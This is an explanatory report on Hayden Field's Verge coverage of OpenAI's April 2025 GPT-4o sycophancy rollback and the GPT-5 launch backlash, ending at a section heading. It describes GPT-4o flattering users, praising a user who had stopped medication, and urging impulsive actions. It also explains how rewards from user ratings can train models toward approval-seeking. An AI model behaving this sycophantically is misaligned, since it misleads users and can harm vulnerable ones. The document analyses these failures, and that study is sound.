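# Hayden Field's reporting on GPT-4o's sycophancy and the GPT-5 launch backlash

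## Who is Hayden Field, and which of these stories did Field report?

Hayden Field is the senior AI reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site. Her beat includes OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI twice changed ChatGPT in ways that angered many of its users. In late April it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users complained that the chatbot had turned cold and wanted GPT-4o back. The next day, OpenAI agreed to restore it.

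Field reported on the August episode as it happened. The April episode ended before she joined The Verge, so colleagues wrote the site's articles about it at the time and she covered it only in retrospect.

### From CNBC to The Verge

Field studied journalism and theatre at the University of Georgia. She was an associate editor at *Entrepreneur*, then covered artificial intelligence for the technology site Protocol before moving to Emerging Tech Brew, a newsletter from the media company Morning Brew. CNBC, the business news channel, hired her in spring 2023. Her first day was 24 April, according to *CNBC hires Field to cover tech* (Roush, 2023). According to her biography for a conference of SABEW, a society of business journalists, she had covered AI for six years.

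Field was the AI beat reporter at CNBC. Her author page at The Verge lists some of her CNBC coverage, including the ouster of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the concerns of employees inside Google, Amazon and OpenAI. On 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o launched, she also wrote CNBC's report on the launch, more than a year before users protested at losing the model.

Roush (2025) reported on 23 May 2025, in *CNBC tech reporter Field departs for new opportunity*, that Hayden Field was leaving CNBC after two years. The Verge (2025) announced on 2 June that it had hired her and that she was starting that day. So Field was still at CNBC in April, when OpenAI released and then withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

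According to the announcement, she would lead coverage of the biggest names in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, and also report on how people use AI tools, how the tools are changing society and how regulators respond. A story about users grieving for a chatbot fits both parts of that role, since it concerns a large company's product decision and how people had been using the product. Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, praised her "deep sourcing and sharp analysis".

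### The models and the terms

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model can take in and produce text, images and sound. The name covers a series of versions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts of the April failure, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

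GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, combines several models. A fast one handles most questions, a slower one reasons through harder problems, and software called a router sends each question to one of them. Before then, users could pick a model from a menu, and some had got into the habit of using different models for different jobs.

Sycophancy, in a language model, is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April 2025, described the faulty update as "overly flattering or agreeable". By 2 May OpenAI had added that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, and may do so by fitting its answers to the quirks of the people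 who judge them instead of making the answers better.

One case from April shows how sycophancy can go beyond excessive politeness. Del Valle's *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* ("glazing" is slang for lavish praise) described a screenshot in which a user told GPT-4o that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through phone calls. The reply congratulated the user on speaking their truth.

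A chatbot's default personality is the tone and manner it has before the user changes any settings. Users can alter it, for instance by giving ChatGPT standing instructions about how to answer. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and conceded that no single default could suit them all. A change to the default immediately reaches everyone who has kept it, and most of them did not ask for the change.

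The remaining two terms describe what OpenAI did in each episode. A rollback withdraws an update and returns users to an earlier version of the same model. OpenAI did this in April. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday the 25th, began the rollback on Monday the 28th, and took about 24 hours to complete it.

Retiring a model, which the industry also calls deprecation, means removing it from ChatGPT altogether. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o for everyone except Pro subscribers, then restored it for other paying subscribers after the protests. OpenAI finally retired the model on 13 February 2026, though outside developers could still use some versions through its programming interface and build them into their own products.

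The GPT-4o that people missed in August was a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, though the two are often confused. The protesters were therefore not demanding the return of the April update. Altman, at least, still thought the restored model lacked restraint, and in August he described GPT-4o as annoying to most users.

### Who wrote what

Three reporters covered the April episode for The Verge. Gaby Del Valle, a policy reporter, wrote about the update when Altman first admitted that it was too flattering. Jay Peters then reported OpenAI's first explanation in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*, a headline that quotes the company. Emma Roth covered the second explanation in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, which described the company's admission about testing and what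 it believed had gone wrong.

Several Verge reporters again shared the coverage in August. Alex Heath wrote the launch-day story, and Roth reported the next day that GPT-4o was coming back. Field's short post on GPT-5's personality appears in The Verge's *Openai Archive* (2025) for that month, among items by Heath, Peters, Richard Lawler and Jess Weatherbed. Her long piece on the launch, *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025), followed a few days later.

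| Date | Reporter | Kind of piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | Del Valle | News report | Altman's admission that GPT-4o had become too flattering |
| On or soon after 29 April | Peters | News report | OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback |
| On or soon after 2 May | Roth | News report | OpenAI's second explanation |
| 7 August | Heath | News report | Release of GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users |
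| 8 August | Roth | News report | Return of GPT-4o |
| About 12 August | **Field** | Short post | Altman's plan to change GPT-5's personality |
| August | Heath | Interviews | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman |
| 15 August | **Field** | Analysis | Reception of GPT-5 |
| 18 September | **Field** | Podcast interview | Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* |
| 12 November | **Field** | Product report | GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5 |

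Field's four pieces all appeared after GPT-4o's return. In them, she mostly assessed the launch once the first reactions were in, then followed the question of personality and attachment through the autumn. She did not break the news of the launch or the reversal, and Heath did the long interview with the executive in charge of ChatGPT.

### What each kind of piece can show

The short post is the least substantial of the four, with only a headline and two quotations from a message Altman posted on X. Field adds no comment. The post is good evidence of what Altman promised and roughly when, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the promise or whether users were any happier afterwards.

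Her 15 August analysis contains far more material. Field drew on Altman's remarks at a press briefing, posts from X and Reddit, and the opinions of named commentators such as Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a prominent voice on AI. She also tried the model herself, and she made clear that it was a matter of her own taste when she preferred GPT-4o's wedding toast to GPT-5's in a comparison OpenAI had published to show off GPT-5. The piece is a useful record of how the launch was received by people who follow AI closely or felt strongly enough to post. It is weaker on how common those reactions were, because people who are content with a new chatbot seldom post about it and Field had no survey or usage figures to set against the complaints. The piece gives one sentence to users who had relied on ChatGPT for emotional support and quotes none of them.

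The guests in the two most relevant interviews had different kinds of direct knowledge. Heath interviewed Turley, who ran the product and could explain the company's decisions from the inside, but who also had every reason to present them well. On *Decoder*, The Verge's podcast, Field interviewed another journalist, Hill, who had written about people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling", in the words of one of her headlines. Hill could describe cases that neither OpenAI nor Field had made public. Listeners hear about those cases second hand, so anyone who wants to weigh them needs to read Hill's articles too.

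The report on GPT-5.1 is more routine launch coverage. Field published it on 12 November, the day OpenAI released the model, when ordinary users had barely begun to try it. A launch-day report can show which features a company has added and how the company describes them, but it can offer very little evidence about whether a "warmer" default personality is better for the people who talk to it.

The April articles by Field's colleagues have a similar limit. Peters and Roth each worked mainly from a single OpenAI blog post, so their articles relay the company's account of its own mistake, though an unusually frank one. Both posts are still online. Peters's quotations match the first post, and Roth's match the second except for a couple of small differences, such as "key issues" where the post has "key problems".

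For Del Valle's report, a Verge editor also typed the message about medication and radio signals into ChatGPT, and got a more measured answer than the one in the screenshot. The screenshot could still be genuine, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had also already changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation begins, to curb the flattery. The editor may well have been testing a partly repaired chatbot.

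## Why did OpenAI withdraw the April 2025 update to GPT-4o?

OpenAI withdrew the update because the new version praised and agreed with users almost regardless of what they told it. OpenAI tests every update, and the fullest accounts of why it released this one are its own, published on 2 May 2025, and a *New York Times* investigation from that November, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Both say that some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings, but the company went ahead because users in a trial liked the model.

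### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Users complained right away, and many posted screenshots. One told GPT-4o that they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Another claimed to have saved a toaster by steering a runaway trolley into several animals, and ChatGPT praised them for prioritizing "what mattered most to you in the moment" (Gerken, BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). A third pitched a gag business selling literal shit on a stick, and the model called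 the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 (VentureBeat, 2025, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*).

Some of these users were plainly trying to provoke a ridiculous answer, so the screenshots are poor evidence of how often the model flattered people in ordinary use. But it did flatter people who asked ordinary questions. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and the model calling the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer".

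Altman conceded on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI made a stopgap change to the system prompt on 27 April. Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator then posted what he said were the old and new versions. The old version included the instruction to "try to match the user’s vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had not confirmed that the old wording was part of the problem when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it on 30 April.

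OpenAI began the rollback on Monday, 28 April, and posted its first explanation the next day. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not explain why its tests had missed the problem until its second post, on 2 May.

### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI starts each update from a model already trained on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals might score whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. Engineers give each signal a weight, and the combination of signals and weights shapes how the finished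 model behaves.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. The April update combined several changes, including to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One change in the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

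An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.70 on the main reward and 0.50 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.80. Let *w* be the weight on ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the main reward. The totals are:

- Candid: 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.50*w* = 0.70 − 0.20*w*
- Flattering: 0.60(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w* = 0.60 + 0.20*w*

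The two are equal when 0.40*w* = 0.10, so the flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 0.25.

| Weight on ratings (invented) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The example also shows why testing changes one at a time can mislead. If two changes each added 0.15 to the weight on user approval, the candid answer would still score higher when either change was tested alone. Together they would bring the weight to 0.30, and the flattering answer would score higher. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights.

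A small difference in reward can have a large effect on behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically that when training optimizes only weakly for reward, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Their idealized version of training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

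If ratings have a weight of 0.40 in the earlier example with invented answers, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would then give the flattering one about 65% of the time with β at 10, and about 95% of the time with β at 50.

All this assumes that users reward flattery, and the evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more validating answer more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. The exception most relevant to ChatGPT came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers. The margin there was 23.4 points when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the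 researchers' automated grader judged invalid. Without OpenAI's own ratings, outsiders can't tell how closely ChatGPT's users resembled those voters.

### What part did memory play?

ChatGPT's memory feature lets it store details about a user and use them in later conversations. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Later research gives more reason to suspect memory. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage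 points. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models given the plain chat history, and that extracting memories from the chat substantially increased sycophancy.

These results make memory a plausible contributor, but none of them comes from the April version of GPT-4o, and how much memory contributed is unknown.

### Why the tests let the update through

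Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, though they also cover questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns with those of other users.

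The offline evaluations looked good because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users, but had not made this research part of the release process.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. A short trial could also easily miss the effect of constant flattery. Before OpenAI published either explanation, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become unbearable when every answer is flattering, according to Nolan.

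Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company chose to rely on the good test results over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Methods for testing sycophancy already existed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had measured it in assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its code and data were public. One of its tests compared a chatbot's feedback on a piece of writing with the feedback it gave when the user also said they liked or disliked it. A change in the feedback was a sign of sycophancy, since the writing was the same.

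### The version called "HH"

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gave a more detailed account of the decision. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

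A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

This warning is sharper than the one OpenAI described. Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a finding of the hands-on tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would think the testers felt little more than vague unease.

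The accounts also differ on what made the trial a success. OpenAI wrote that users had liked the model and mentioned "usage patterns" only in its general description of A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told them the company tracks returning users because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return for the flattery, and a count of returning users doesn't separate these reasons.

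OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, whereas the reporters wrote that its teams had identified a single cause, training that gave too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's account is more cautious and was an early assessment, published a week after the release. The newspaper had more time and many more sources, though some were anonymous and readers can't check the internal messages.

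The two accounts differ again on the replacement, which OpenAI described as more balanced and the reporters described as sycophantic too.

### A breach of OpenAI's own rules

The update also broke a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Under the section headed "Don't be sycophantic", the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases a question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. When someone asks for criticism of their work, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* shows that this wording dates from the expanded Spec of February 2025, two months before the update.

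The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates the rule with a user who shares a definition of the US electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". In a good answer, the assistant says the definition is accurate and suggests details that could be added.

Before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman he was worried that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so plainly at odds with the ones the company intended. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests, so it did not know that the model was disobeying the company's goals.

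Besides writing a rule down, a company has to reward the model for following it during training and then check the result. Adler also told Goldman that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. A test full of absurd business ideas would then not detect subtler flattery.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. If that rule had been in force in April, the testers' unease could have stopped the update.

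OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec. In its first explanation, the company had said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, although Altman had posted about it on X. It also promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. Its release notes for a voice update on 7 June 2025 include such a list.

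OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It said on 29 April that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure that. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wanted OpenAI to use such ratings only to assess models and never to train them.

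## What did Field report about the GPT-5 launch and its backlash?

In her main article on the launch, Field argued that GPT-5 had fallen short of the expectations OpenAI had built up. When the article appeared on 15 August 2025, the company had already brought GPT-4o back and was about to make GPT-5 friendlier.

### The launch week

On Thursday 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, without a transition period. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, existing chats begun with GPT-4o would now open in GPT-5, and those begun with o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, would open in the slower GPT-5 Thinking.

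OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised better writing, coding and health advice, fewer factual errors and less sycophancy. Since withdrawing the April update, the company had developed new sycophancy tests and trained the model on examples that would normally lead it to agree too readily. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI did not name the model that scored 14.5%, though the passage compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The figures don't measure how often either model flatters people in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

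Many users were dissatisfied. Roth (2025) collected complaints from Reddit in *ChatGPT is bringing back 4o as an option because people missed it*. One person had thought of GPT-4.5 as their only friend and now got a single sentence of "cut-and-dry corporate bs". Another said that talking to GPT-5 felt like cheating on GPT-4o. Some complaints were more practical. One user canceled their subscription because they had been using GPT-4o for creative work, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and had lost all three overnight. Others found the new answers slower, shorter and less accurate.

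GPT-5's router failed for part of launch day, which worsened the backlash. Altman admitted in a post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans. Casey Newton dated the decision to Sunday the 10th in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, but Willison and Roth recorded it on the 8th. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. By then Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

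### What Field reported, tried and inferred

Field opened her 15 August analysis with OpenAI's promises. Altman had told reporters that he never wanted to go back from GPT-5, compared it to the first iPhone with a Retina display, and said that chatting with it was like talking to "a PhD-level expert". The night before the announcement, he posted a picture of the Death Star. This part of the article supports her point that OpenAI encouraged the high expectations, and it is easy to check because much of it quotes public statements.

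She then described mistakes that other people had found. Social media users had got GPT-5 to insist that "blueberry" contains three b's, and a map of the United States included "Krizona" and "New Jefst". Field did not say she had reproduced any of these errors. They make the PhD comparison look silly, but they are weak evidence about the model's general reliability. Language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so they often get questions about spelling wrong. OpenAI reported that, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use and with web search switched on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Field mentioned that GPT-5 hallucinated less, but she did not mention that the router had broken, which may explain some of the poor answers on the first day.

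Field made a broader claim about GPT-5's writing, describing "a widespread understanding" that the new model had made ChatGPT less eloquent. She cited viral posts calling it robotic and cold, and a Reddit discussion in which Altman asked whether GPT-5 wrote better and got many comments defending GPT-4o. She also preferred GPT-4o's wedding toast, but this was only her opinion of a single example.

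Other reviewers liked the writing. Platformer called GPT-5 "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing, among other tasks. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the experts Field quoted, listed better writing as one of the model's two big gains. Some of the disagreement may come from people judging different things, since someone could think GPT-5 wrote a better short story and still miss the way GPT-4o talked to them.

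Field tested GPT-5's coding herself. A puzzle game she made with it "had a bunch of glitches", while simpler projects such as an interactive embroidery lesson worked. She also cited a popular leaderboard on which one version of GPT-5 ranked first for coding, ahead of Anthropic's Claude. But Peter Wildeford, another of her experts, noted in his review, *GPT-5*, that the model scored below Claude 4.1 Opus when the research group Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems.

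The three experts named in her article were all underwhelmed, but for different reasons. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In his newsletter, he pointed to the prediction market Polymarket, where OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was about as good as past trends suggested it would be.

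Field mostly discussed GPT-5 as if it were a single model, while Mowshowitz judged each version separately. He thought GPT-5 Thinking was a substantial upgrade over o3, but the fast version was not much better than GPT-4o except in its personality and reduced sycophancy, and even the sycophancy "still isn’t great". Field's readers could easily miss that people who used only the fast version had much less reason to be impressed.

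Field concluded that modest gains in coding and accuracy could bring AI companies more profit than a model that amazes ordinary users, because the companies earn most from business customers, government contracts and investment. She also thought improvements in cost and speed might prove "a solid financial bet". These were her own inferences, and she worded them cautiously.

Altman told journalists that business demand had doubled after the release, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article critical of the launch coverage. That figure is OpenAI's own, and a first-week surge may not last. But in November, Field reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was increasingly looking at Anthropic's models because GPT-5 was not a big enough improvement.

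### Was the headline fair?

Field's headline was *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, and people who admired the model largely agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, wrote that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, but called GPT-5 "very obviously a good set of models". He and Obsolete disputed others' further conclusion that AI progress was stalling.

According to Obsolete, critics compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. OpenAI had also released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o3, so users had already seen much of the improvement.

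Some benchmarks also left little room for another large gain. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. After that 42-point gain, only 14 points remained. There was more room on SWE-bench Verified, where a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

The evaluation group METR has a measure that works across all three generations. It estimates how long a programming task can take a human before a model's chance of completing it drops to 50%.

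| Model | Released | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

By this measure, progress had not slowed. The first step was a 33-fold increase over 34 months, which is about 5.1 doublings, or one every 6.7 months. The second was a 27-fold increase over 29 months, which is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 6.1 months. Epoch AI gives slightly different increases, 36-fold and 25-fold, which work out to one doubling every 6.6 and 6.2 months.

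The measure covers programming, though, so someone who used ChatGPT for conversation or recipes would have noticed little of that improvement. Epoch AI also warns that there is no single objective measure of long-term progress.

Field traced the excitement about GPT-5 to the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but gave no figures comparing the two models, so a reader could conclude that more than two years of work had achieved very little. She called the advances "mostly incremental" and noted that GPT-5 beat its predecessors on many tests, but she did not say that progress had stopped. Other publications went further. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and *The New Yorker* asked whether it might not get much better.

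Later progress has not borne out those fears. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so GPT-5 came out during a period of rapid improvement. By January 2026, Willison (2026) believed that incremental improvements had taken GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 across "an invisible capability line", and that they could handle much harder coding problems. His observation fits Field's argument that small gains in coding could be worth a lot, even if they disappoint people expecting a spectacle.

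### From a warmer GPT-5 to eight presets

Field's short post from about 12 August covered the complaint that GPT-5 was cold. Altman had said that OpenAI would make the model "feel warmer" without making it as annoying as GPT-4o, and that users needed more ways to customize its personality. The Verge reported in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also talked about bringing GPT-4o's "warmth" to GPT-5.

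OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Users who missed GPT-4o's manner could have tried Listener, which OpenAI presented as thoughtful and supportive, but they had to find the setting and turn it on, and they would still have been using GPT-5.

On 15 August, the day Field's long analysis appeared, OpenAI announced that it was also changing GPT-5's default personality. The company said users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI said these were not flattery and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality.

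Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The two can differ, since users learn something from "good question" if a chatbot says it only when the question is good. OpenAI's statement gave no figure and didn't describe the tests, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests would catch a chatbot that praises every question.

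OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. Field's report, *OpenAI says the brand-new GPT-5.1 is ‘warmer’*, listed eight presets: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Only Professional, Candid and Quirky were new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025) explains that Friendly and Efficient were new names for Listener and Robot. Field also reported that GPT-5 would stay available for three months (OpenAI's announcement limits this to paying subscribers), a clear change from August.

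Field quoted Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, as saying that ChatGPT, with more than 800 million users, was "well past the point of one-size-fits-all". Simo also wrote that OpenAI had to be "vigilant" about people becoming attached to its models, a warning that Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* included but Field's report did not.

Presets don't solve the problem of what the default should be, because many people never change their settings. GPT-5.1 was warmer by default too, and one of OpenAI's own examples suggests a possible drawback. A user who has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that "most people probably didn’t think that". GPT-5.1 replied, "no, they didn’t", and added that anyone who noticed had probably respected the user for powering through. Neither model had information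 about what the colleagues thought. GPT-5.1's answer may well be more comforting, but it is more certain than the evidence allows.

OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone since. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to sound "more natural in everyday conversations".

### Can a chatbot be warm without being sycophantic?

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tested this directly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and Rocher (2025) reported that warmth made models less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. They released a first version of the paper in July 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, and *Nature* published the final version the following April.

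For that version, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained four open models of different sizes and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

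The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with clear right answers, on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Sometimes they added a remark about the user's feelings, a mistaken belief, or both. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

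| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On questions without added remarks, the average increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

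Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warmth therefore probably caused the extra mistakes, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

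Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy than training it to be warm. How much accuracy each of ChatGPT's preset personalities loses may therefore depend on how OpenAI produces it.

The experiment did not include GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's training is more elaborate than imitating rewritten replies. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer will have the same effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. It is not yet known whether either method would work.

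OpenAI's August result could be correct, because adding a few friendly phrases is a much smaller change than retraining a model on thousands of warm replies, and the company said it had checked for sycophancy. But the Oxford models did worst when users were emotional or mistaken, and OpenAI did not say whether its tests included such messages. OpenAI also gave no sycophancy figure when it announced GPT-5.1, which made the default warmer again.

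## What did OpenAI say about users' attachment, and how did Field question it?

OpenAI executives said in August 2025 that they already knew some users were growing attached to ChatGPT but had not expected such strong feelings about one model. In September, Field asked whether anyone should believe that, and what it would cost to keep offering GPT-4o to the people who wanted it.

### What Altman and Turley said

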